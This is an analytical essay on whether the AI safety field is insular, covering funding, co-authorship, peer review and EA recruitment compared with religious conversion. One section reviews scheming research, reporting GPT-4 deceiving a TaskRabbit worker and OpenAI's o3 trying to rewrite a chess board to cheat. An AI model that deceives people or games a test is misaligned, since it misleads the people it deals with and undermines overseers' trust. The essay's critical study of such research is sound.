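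### AI safety as an "epistemic community"

The fullest academic case that these networks make the field insular comes from Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, writing in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their view, people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority) have merged into this community.

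According to a talk summary from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, the researchers examined four of the community's activities: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities both hold the community together and produce its knowledge. Someone new to a forum might make friends there, learn what its readers consider a good argument, and later publish research for those readers. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence how other people think about AI.

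Ahmed described the research on the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. The team began in 2022 by looking at who had received money from the FTX Future Fund. The people drawn to the field had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, though some came from philosophy and physics. They tended to have read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. Most of those Ahmed interviewed seemed earnest, and not all considered themselves effective altruists. Many seemed to want a place to discuss these ideas without stigma.

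A study of this kind can explain how a community works, but not how much of the field belongs to that community. Researchers who start from one fund's grantees will naturally find people with a funder in common. The study had no comparison group. Particle physicists also share textbooks, values and ideas about what counts as evidence, so some of what Ahmed and colleagues describe may be true of any specialty. The study can't settle whether the community's beliefs about AI are correct either, since an insular group can still reach true conclusions.

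### How alike the recruits are

AE Studio's survey provides the best figures on recruits' demographics and politics. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that 84% of the roughly 125 respondents were men, or about five men to each woman, though it elsewhere gives the ratio as nine to one. About 55% were politically progressive and only four people were conservative. The respondents were also young, and recruiting is concentrated in a few universities, which further supports the claim that recruits are alike. But engineering is mostly male too, and a survey advertised on LessWrong will mainly reach people in the networks that critics call insular.

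Respondents' opinions were less uniform than their backgrounds. Berg and colleagues asked them for their own views and then for what they thought the alignment community believed, and the two answers often differed.

| Subject | Respondents' own view | Their guess about the community |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most people expect it |
| Whether capabilities and alignment work are incompatible | Generally no | Generally yes |
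| Whether alignment should involve more disciplines | Over 55% said yes | Lukewarm |
| Most promising research | Testing models for dangerous behaviour, and interpretability | The same |

Respondents also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence compared with qualities such as a strong work ethic.

These mistakes count against the idea that everyone in the field thinks alike. They also suggest how a field can look more uniform than it is. A researcher who doubts that AGI is close may keep quiet if they wrongly believe that nearly all their colleagues expect it soon. The next newcomer will then hear only the other view.

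Respondents generally didn't think that their own field was on track to succeed or that its existing projects covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio has an interest in this result because it works on what it calls neglected approaches, but it has published the anonymised data for others to check.

Shared reading can also leave gaps in what people know. In Field's survey, the safety researchers were more familiar than other respondents with ideas such as instrumental convergence, but slightly less familiar with concepts from mainstream machine learning. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, so the second difference could easily be due to chance.

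### Who writes papers together

Co-authorship is a more objective measure of insularity than opinion. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, all on AI safety or AI ethics, the study of harms such as biased decisions. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher.

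It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. Let *S* be the number of collaborations within safety, *E* the number within ethics, and *X* the number between the two. The figures for safety and ethics are then

*S* ÷ (*S* + *X*) and *E* ÷ (*E* + *X*),

while the overall figure is

(*S* + *E*) ÷ (*S* + *E* + *X*).

A collaboration between the groups lowers both groups' separate figures but counts only once in the total. The published percentages fit this way of counting exactly, and imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. About 83 of the 100 therefore stayed within a group, compared with about 51 if the same people had paired up at random, so the groups are much more separate than chance would make them.

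Some of this separation comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so writing a paper together automatically makes two people look more alike. Their main statistical check, which shuffles the labels among authors, doesn't remove this effect. They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the share was still 53% with shuffled labels. Most of it therefore reflects a few people writing with a great many others, which makes it weaker evidence of a fragile link between the groups than it first appears.

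More importantly, the study measures the distance between safety and ethics, not between the networks and everyone else. An academic who works on robustness and has never heard of LessWrong counts as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints (papers released without peer review) and forum posts, so they would have missed researchers who publish only for people they know. Nobody seems to have tested whether the networks make the field insular, which would require recording how each author entered the field and then comparing their co-authors.

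### Hiring people one knows

Transformer supports its claim about hiring mostly with examples, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Transformer published this criticism even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

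Employers have a reasonable defence. Altair's point that he doesn't have to vet people he already knows matters most for a team of four or five, where one bad hire is a serious setback. The field was also tiny for most of its history, and a few dozen people working on an unpopular problem would be expected to know one another. Transformer notes that academics often marry each other too, and accepts that close ties are unsurprising when the pool of talent is small.

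This defence of hiring through acquaintances was stronger when there were few applicants. MATS now rejects more than nine in ten, so employers who hire this way are passing over many capable strangers. The practice is particularly hard on researchers switching into alignment, who may have ten years of good research but no friends in the Berkeley networks.

No one has published the share of alignment jobs that go to acquaintances of the people hiring. The figures from 80,000 Hours' headhunting and MATS's admissions don't help much, because they don't show whether the people making the final choice already knew the person they picked. Employers could answer much of the question by recording how they first heard of each person they hire and checking a few years later whether the acquaintances did better work than the strangers.

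### Whether funders set the agenda

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to EA donors funding university groups that recruit students, who learn that "AI safety" means preventing a future catastrophe. In Gebru's view, this definition excludes harms that are already happening, such as wrongful arrests caused by faulty face recognition, and the people working on those harms lose talent, money and attention. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument" and cite Gebru's Wired article about EA as one of its sources.

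Ahmed has a similar complaint about career advice. 80,000 Hours favours problems that are important, solvable and neglected. It used to argue that many people worked on AI ethics but almost nobody worked on extinction risk. Ahmed told Overthink that extinction risk is no longer neglected, and asked what the community would now do with its power.

The distraction argument assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same people and money. A student who joined a campus group out of fear of extinction might otherwise have gone into finance, as Nanda nearly did, rather than into research on bias. Roytburg and Miller's collection has 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so ethics has not disappeared from the conferences, though these counts don't show how much ethics research there would have been without EA. Gebru's point about the name is harder to answer, because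 a student whose first course on AI safety is all about loss of control will probably use the term that way for years.

Some people inside the field also think funders have too much influence. According to Transformer, Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Saphra and a co-author joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza".

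The LessWrong post *A genealogy of AI safety* tabulates 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, including grants and the founding of organisations. The listed grants gave interpretability only about $1 million, but research interest, measured by preprints, was about 37 times the level expected from that funding. If grantmakers made interpretability fashionable, they did so with very little money. But the table leaves out salaries at AI companies, and Anthropic has employed interpretability researchers for years, so the figures are weak evidence for or against Hendrycks's complaint about the company.

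The author also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which would considerably weaken the charge of insularity, but this is unproven. The author's table lists about $335 million in grants for 2024 to mid-2026, with governments providing the largest share. Coefficient Giving alone reports commitments of $519 million for 2024 and 2025. The table counts only individually listed grants, so it must be missing a great deal of philanthropy.

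The same author counts 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year. More organisations could mean more independence, unless most of them apply to the same funder.

Defenders of the early funders say that nobody else was willing to pay. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, and EA donors took up the problem unusually early. This explains why the money came from so few sources, and most alignment researchers would presumably prefer it to no money. But it doesn't make applicants any freer to propose work that the main funder dislikes. The best evidence that a large funder sets the agenda would be if its grantees changed topics soon after its priorities changed, while similar researchers with other income didn't.

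### Escaping outside review

David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences. In *Publish or perish*, a 2023 post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, he wrote that they usually said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

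The first answer is close to an admission that the field is insular, but the others are about skill and time. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Commenters on Krueger's post had other objections. One, who had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong, preferred open discussion in the comments to private discussion among a journal's reviewers. Another thought that for some projects, writing a conference paper would at least halve the amount of research that got done.

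A commenter on Krueger's side replied that publication is a public good. The author does all the work of writing a paper, while much of the benefit goes to readers who can build on it. Researchers will therefore skip some papers that would have been worth writing for the field's sake, even if they judge their own interests correctly. Someone suggested that funders should insist on work that outsiders can follow, but the objection was that thousands of academics already work under such a rule, and a dozen more would change little.

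According to Transformer, researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Reviewers at those venues who knew the older work could have pointed it out.

#### The comparison with ape language

Twelve researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute wrote the most detailed criticism of the resulting research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its users don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

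The ape researchers lived with their animals, badly wanted them to succeed, and wrote down their most impressive moments. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan for the first time, she signed "water bird". Nobody worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and the field's funding collapsed.

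Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in scheming research. They say researchers rely on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in exaggerated terms. In a famous example, GPT-4 lied to a worker it had hired through the website TaskRabbit to get help with a visual puzzle. People who retell this story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the site on GPT-4's behalf. In another study, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, which could simply be obedience. In a third, researchers counted surprising chess moves as attempts to cheat. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 did cheat in that study, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

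They connect these weaknesses to the networks. They write that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that expects very powerful AI soon, and that this creates a risk of groupthink. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cited had been formally peer reviewed. They also praise the field for sharing data and code, and say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously. Their review covers work up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show how later models behave.

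The faults in the experiments are well documented, but the explanation for them is less so. Summerfield and colleagues don't count the overlapping authors or compare their work with scheming research by outsiders. They acknowledge that people studying other risks from AI also report their results selectively. The history of ape language research also suggests that working in universities doesn't prevent such faults, since those researchers were academics. One of them found the mistake by counting carefully.

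#### How much review there is now

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure the problem with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such checks could still be as high as 28%. The standard is also harsh, because replications usually appear too late for the original paper to cite them. Navaie checked the papers alone and has no matching figure for ordinary machine learning, where such citations may be just as rare. Four of the ten papers were about training models on human feedback, which is now standard throughout the industry, so the result may have little to do with EA.

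Some research goes without outside review for commercial reasons. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's internal reviewers mostly worried about appearances, and set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Safety researchers at such a company might publish less than they would like even if none of them had ties to effective altruism.

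The field has moved closer to the mainstream. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 34 preprints on mechanistic interpretability in 2020 and 657 in 2025. Preprints don't have to pass review, but the 2,874 safety papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection appeared in conference proceedings. Safety research as a whole therefore no longer lacks outside scrutiny. The theoretical work and quick experiments that people post on LessWrong may still lack it, and nobody has measured how much of the networks' output they make up.

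A group of researchers has also announced a journal for alignment. Their post, *An alignment journal*, describes peer review in the field as "particularly fragmented" and says that conferences and existing journals serve some researchers well but leave others without a suitable place to publish. Whether the journal makes the field less insular will depend on who reviews for it. Reviewers from within alignment could catch technical errors but would be less likely to question assumptions they share with the authors.

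## Whether recruitment resembles religious conversion

Suspicion, as well as the neglect of peer review, kept academics away from alignment. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that until recently they felt the way people do towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". At a freshers' fair in Cambridge, an organiser overheard about ten groups of three students call EA a cult after passing its stall. That was roughly 30 of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who came through.

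Part of the resemblance is harmless. Choirs and political parties also recruit through friends, go away for weekends together and use words that outsiders don't know. The comparison becomes a criticism if the process that convinces people of AI risk would have worked about as well with a bad argument. A friend who explains the argument over several months, and stays a friend when you reject it, is persuading you in the ordinary way. It is different if you have no time to look for opposing arguments, or if you could lose a job for disagreeing.

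### Lofland and Stark's model

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) contains the most cited model of conversion, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. It describes the early American followers of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, who believed they were saving the world, but disguises the group's name. Lofland and Stark observed the group from early 1962. By mid-1963 it had 21 converts, and they had full information on 15 of them. Members typically lived together, put their wages into a common fund and spent their free time looking for more recruits.

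Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions for conversion, each of which narrows the pool of possible converts. The first six were enough to make someone a "verbal convert", who sincerely professed the belief but did little about it. The seventh, daily contact with committed members, produced "total converts", who put their lives at the group's disposal. People usually grew attached to members before they came to believe, and several did so while they still found the doctrine hard to accept. Lofland and Stark concluded that final conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

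In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose members chant to a sacred scroll. Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert. They also analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper, though only 330 had enough detail for most of the comparisons.

| Condition in the 1965 model | What Snow and Phillips found |
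|---|---|
| Acute, lasting tension | 69% recalled a "spiritual" problem such as lack of purpose, but some noticed their problems only after joining |
| A religious way of seeing problems | 22% clearly had one |
| Seeing oneself as a religious seeker | At most 22% |
| A turning point in life | 72% mentioned a possible one, such as losing a job |
| Bonds with members | Friends or relatives had recruited 82% |
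| Weak ties outside the group | Not needed, and outside ties often grew stronger |
| Intensive contact with members | Essential |

Snow and Phillips thought that only two of the conditions were necessary for conversion, bonds with members and intensive contact with them. They pointed out that nobody had compared converts with other Americans, who also report plenty of troubles, and that converts learn to see their old lives as miserable. One man had thought he was a saint until he took up chanting and came to think he was rotten. Rudy and Greil (1984) reviewed ten case studies and also found the same two conditions indispensable. According to Breschel, Lofland later said that the model was an example for one movement and not meant for wider use.

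Neither of the remaining conditions is sinister, since a medical student who likes doctors and spends every day among them meets both. Conversion doesn't imply coercion either. Snow and Phillips saw little evidence that most converts of their time had joined involuntarily. It is therefore not enough for a critic of alignment recruiting to show that recruits made friends and then changed their minds.

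### Testimony from student groups

A former president of Columbia University's EA group has given the most detailed account of being persuaded too quickly. Three months after getting involved, the student flew to San Francisco for EA Global and then a retreat for people building the movement. Almost everyone at the retreat said that AI safety was the most important problem. The student knew that no single conversation should count for much, but couldn't help being convinced by so many. The student went home committed to AI safety and only began to have doubts several months later.

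Twenty people who agree may all have taken the same introductory course and be repeating one argument, and a newcomer can't easily tell this from twenty independent judgments. The former president also complained that retreats leave no time to check anything. For five days, confident strangers present unfamiliar arguments, and anyone who leaves to read the counterarguments misses the networking. Afterwards, people in EA welcomed the student's belief in AI safety without asking for reasons, but expected reasons once the student stopped believing.

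As president, the student later treated others the same way. In the last week of an introductory course, five participants said which problem they thought most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety, though neither of those two had a background in AI. The president urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. If many organisers do this, the later stages will be full of people who agree about AI even if nobody has changed anyone's mind. The former president suspects that something like this explains much of the agreement, and that most people who become highly engaged already held similar views.

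The student also complained about pay. They received what they called an outrageous amount for running a college club, and doubted that it had made them or other organisers work harder. They suggested paying only those in financial need, or cutting the rate to something like $15 an hour. A paid organiser who begins to doubt the cause has a salary to lose, although this student resigned anyway.

The same president ran a retreat for new members from Columbia and three other universities, but it convinced none of them to take EA seriously, and the president felt like a failure. That reaction is more worrying than the retreat itself, because an organiser who sees an unconvinced guest as a failure has little reason to help guests find the best objections.

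Another critic objected to recruiters who read from prepared scripts and kept notes on students in contact databases without asking them. One organiser admitted that they would "kind of want to" play a series of moves if it would turn an undergraduate into an AI safety researcher. The critic argued that groups that count highly engaged members will favour newcomers who long to be told what to do with their lives over those who keep finding flaws in the argument. Each organiser's choice might be reasonable, but over time the movement would lose the people best able to correct it.

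This critic had read many of Yudkowsky's essays before university, but the local EA group's eagerness still put them off. They came round later through older effective altruists who were interesting to talk to and never tried to convert them. As Lofland and Stark would have predicted, friendship can succeed after a pitch has failed, though in this case it involved almost no pressure.

#### Summer schools for teenagers

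The student press has described programmes that reach people even earlier. Cherwell's *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me* is a first-person account of Leaf, a ten-day summer school in Oxford that spent over £2,000 on each participant in 2022. The participants, who were about 17, got restaurant meals and bowling evenings along with sessions on ranking the world's problems, and staff showed them admiring videos of Sam Bankman-Fried. About a month after first hearing of EA, the writer attended a conference in Berlin, where members cheerfully agreed that the movement was something like a cult.

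The writer never became a total convert, or probably even a verbal one. They are no longer formally involved, though they have been vegetarian since Leaf and worry more about doing something useful. They suspect that many fellow participants cared mainly about essay prizes and free trips to European capitals. Snow and Machalek (1983) warned sociologists against treating everyone who joins a group as a convert, and the warning applies especially to groups that give their recruits money. Moon's followers handed over their wages, whereas a teenager at Leaf could enjoy the hospitality and learn the vocabulary without believing any of the ideas. Leaf's director told Cherwell that some alumni had gone on to raise money for effective charities or to research how governments could make better decisions.

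34th Street Magazine, a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, found similar programmes in North America. Its article *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* quotes Samuel Ratnam, who became "AI safety-pilled" through a fellowship for high school students. He says the fellowship's worksheets feel as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and that he later returned as a facilitator and tried to have the same effect on others. He now does alignment research, so he evidently doesn't see the experience as a reason to reject what it taught him.

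Other people reacted by leaving or keeping their distance. Crystal Lin quit as co-president of the University of Toronto's EA club because she disliked feeling so instrumental. She found her mentors at the Centre for Effective Altruism "proselytize-y", though she thought the ideas were interesting. Another student attended the Atlas Fellowship, a summer camp for people aged 13 to 19. On the last night, an instructor took her aside, set a timer, and argued that biology might explain why men did better in EA. She was in tears when the timer went off, but stayed to argue back. She has limited her contact with EA ever since.

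All of these people gave their accounts after they had made up their minds. McKinnon, writing on the sociology of religion, observes that conversion makes people reconstruct their life stories more sharply than usual, and leaving a movement presumably does too. The former Columbia president says that feeling betrayed made their account more aggressive than they intended. An enthusiastic alumnus may have forgotten some early discomfort.

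### A workshop that was also a job interview

Arthur's *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI* describes one of the workshops for computer scientists that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality. He was a programmer from France with little background in AI safety. MIRI first paid him to do a two-day project, and he earned more in two hours than a French doctoral student earned in a day. He did well and went to California for five intense days.

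The programme included circling, a group exercise in which, as Arthur understood it, he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings, while people in the building were deciding whether to offer him an internship. He recalled a MIRI employee telling him that his questions showed he hadn't really understood the risks. MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop.

This comes closer than anything in the student accounts to a case where someone could miss out on a job because of honest doubt. MIRI's recruiter replied that Arthur had misdescribed circling and some of the conversations, but agreed that the workshop had decided the outcome and that combining it with an interview was awkward. The recruiter attributed the rejection to Arthur's lack of background in AI safety, which the recruiter had suspected beforehand. Arthur answered that knowing about this suspicion would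 have helped.

The workshop was more careful about raising AI risk than an ordinary recruiter would be. Arthur thought there was a rule against giving people details until they had said they wanted to hear them, because the subject can cause panic. Anna Salamon, who helped run the workshops, said this was only her own usual practice, meant to let people take in a difficult subject at their own pace. Arthur thought the staff cared about participants' wellbeing, and despite his complaints he was glad he went.

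Another commenter said the same awkwardness affects many EA and rationalist gatherings, since a chat at a party can change someone's chances of getting a job. The commenter thought most people had a good time anyway, and wasn't sure what to do about the awkwardness.

### People who stayed without being convinced

A data scientist in Finland joined a university EA group in 2018, soon after starting work as an AI developer. She made friends there, gave to charities that GiveWell recommended and later helped organise events for EA Finland. Nearly four years later she still had no settled view on AI safety.

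A member of the group recommended Paul Christiano's work to her, and she found the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which seemed to her to list things any competent engineer already did. She gave up on *Superintelligence* the first time but later read it, along with a book by Stuart Russell, and took an eight-week introductory course with discussion groups. For a while she decided that "AI" must mean something different in EA, where it seemed to have no limits except computing power, than it did at work, where it was useful but limited.

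She also noticed that she didn't want to make up her mind, because she liked EA and was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter. Friendship was pulling her towards believing that it did, much as the model predicts. She felt anxious about this, but it didn't convince her.

Readers who were convinced of the risk treated Ada-Maaria's doubts with respect. One told her that she knew more about the subject than most of the convinced people in EA, including himself. Another hoped she would continue, because she might find unstated assumptions or even real flaws in the argument. Doubters can also hold senior positions. According to a commenter on the Columbia account, most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with close links to EA, were fairly sceptical that AI threatened human existence.

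Some newcomers feel pressure to think independently. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda recalls hearing that he should form his own beliefs and not just defer to people smarter than him. He found this so stressful that he almost gave up on the field. A group that wanted obedient followers would be unlikely to give this advice, though someone who hears it from people who all agree may feel that only one answer is acceptable.

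### How well the model fits

Lofland and Stark's converts were unhappy about their own lives, with troubles such as a failed business or a bad marriage. Alignment recruits are more often unhappy about the world, and tend to become so after they encounter the ideas. Hazem Hassan, who revived Penn's EA club, told 34th Street Magazine that AI risk had made him less excited about the far future. Moon's early followers, by contrast, expected to help rule a restored earth.

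Seeking fits recruitment better. Hassan was looking for a consistent way to be moral while at middle school in Egypt, and many people find 80,000 Hours by searching for a career that does good. But Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) describe newer research that treats conversion as a gradual and rational search, so a seeker isn't necessarily gullible. Turning points explain very little here, because nearly every student is about to choose a subject or a job, including those who ignore the EA stall.

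Most of the stories involve bonds with members, but Hassan's is an exception. When he arrived at Penn, the club's online chat was empty because the previous organisers had graduated or left to work on AI safety. He read EA forums on his own, and a study in which even sceptical forecasters gave a 7.6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 made him consider changing career. Reading evidently had some of the influence on him that the model attributes to friends.

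The student accounts give almost no evidence that recruits must lose their outside ties. Members stay on their courses and keep their other friends, and the former Columbia president planned to keep seeing the group's organisers after leaving EA. Snow and Phillips suspected that outside ties matter more in groups whose members live together or that the public regards as strange. The shared houses of the Bay Area, where someone can lose a home and a career over one quarrel, are therefore a better place to look for this condition than a campus reading group.

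Retreats and workshops provide intensive contact for only a few days. Moon's followers usually needed weeks or months of it to move from agreement to full commitment. The Columbia student's new belief formed within days and faded within months, which suggests that a retreat can produce agreement more easily than a lasting change of career.

### Whether pressure makes the belief false

A person can reach a true belief for a bad reason. Let *a* be the chance that someone accepts the case for AI risk if it is sound, and *b* the chance if it is unsound. One person's agreement is evidence for the case only if *a* is larger than *b*, and the ratio *a* ÷ *b* measures how strong the evidence is. Now suppose that social pressure wins over a fraction *s* of those who would otherwise have remained unconvinced. The ratio becomes

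(*a* + *s* × (1 − *a*)) ÷ (*b* + *s* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose *a*, the chance that someone agrees if the belief is true, is 60%, and *b*, the chance that they agree if it is false, is 20%. Without pressure, the ratio of *a* to *b* is 3. If pressure persuades half of the doubters in each case, the chances rise to 80% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.33. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Pressure makes agreement weaker evidence for the belief, but not evidence against it, because the ratio stays above 1 until everyone gives in. An outsider should therefore give less weight to how many retreat-goers believe in AI risk and more to the arguments.

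People can also go wrong without a group's influence. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a former believer partly blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to familiar numbers. People usually see probabilities as ordinary percentages, so it feels absurd to give a risk a probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point, even if that is the right answer.

### What organisers said and changed

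Members told 34th Street Magazine that anything resembling indoctrination came from an urgent need for young talent. That urgency explains why they recruit so hard, but it can't justify their methods, because people who wrongly believed a catastrophe was approaching would feel the same urgency.

Other replies conceded more. One commenter on the Columbia account had felt social pressure to accept high estimates of AI risk, and thought local groups found it easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who had reached their own conclusions after careful thought. The commenter wanted AI safety to have its own movement. Someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality said that its workshops deliberately used an intense atmosphere to open people's minds, but taught ways of thinking and avoided pushing conclusions about AI. This person became more doubtful about recruiting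 at universities after learning that student retreats used a similar atmosphere to promote a cause.

In 2018 someone told EA London that giving away books made it look like a cult, and compared the books to free Bibles. Organisers of meetups in Boston lend books instead, which looks less lavish. The Cambridge organiser who overheard the talk of a cult came to prefer groups focused on a particular problem, which require less commitment than adopting a whole identity. Critics also suggested offering pizza to people who had dropped out of introductory courses in exchange for frank feedback. This would be a cheap way to learn what the surveys miss, though nobody seems to have published results from trying it.

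One commenter thought the cult comparison didn't deserve a response. The commenter didn't want the movement to abandon useful methods because of "a few sarcastic teenagers", and preferred to hear from critics who had given EA serious thought. The Cambridge organiser replied that the teenagers were students at a leading university for science, and that it would be a shame to lose capable people over a first impression.

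### Working researchers

Nearly all this testimony comes from students in EA groups. Ada-Maaria and Arthur were working programmers, and the networks did not convince her or hire him. Two people can't represent a profession, but their cases do not support the idea that these methods easily overwhelm people with technical experience.

Vael Gates's interviews provide a better test, because the researchers had no bond with Gates and talked with Gates for only about an hour. The conversation changed many researchers' beliefs but seldom their work. Lofland and Stark would have called most of those whose beliefs changed verbal converts at best, and expected little more from them unless they had friends in the field. A simpler explanation is that established researchers have projects to finish and grants to justify, and that changing direction is hard even for someone who accepts the argument.
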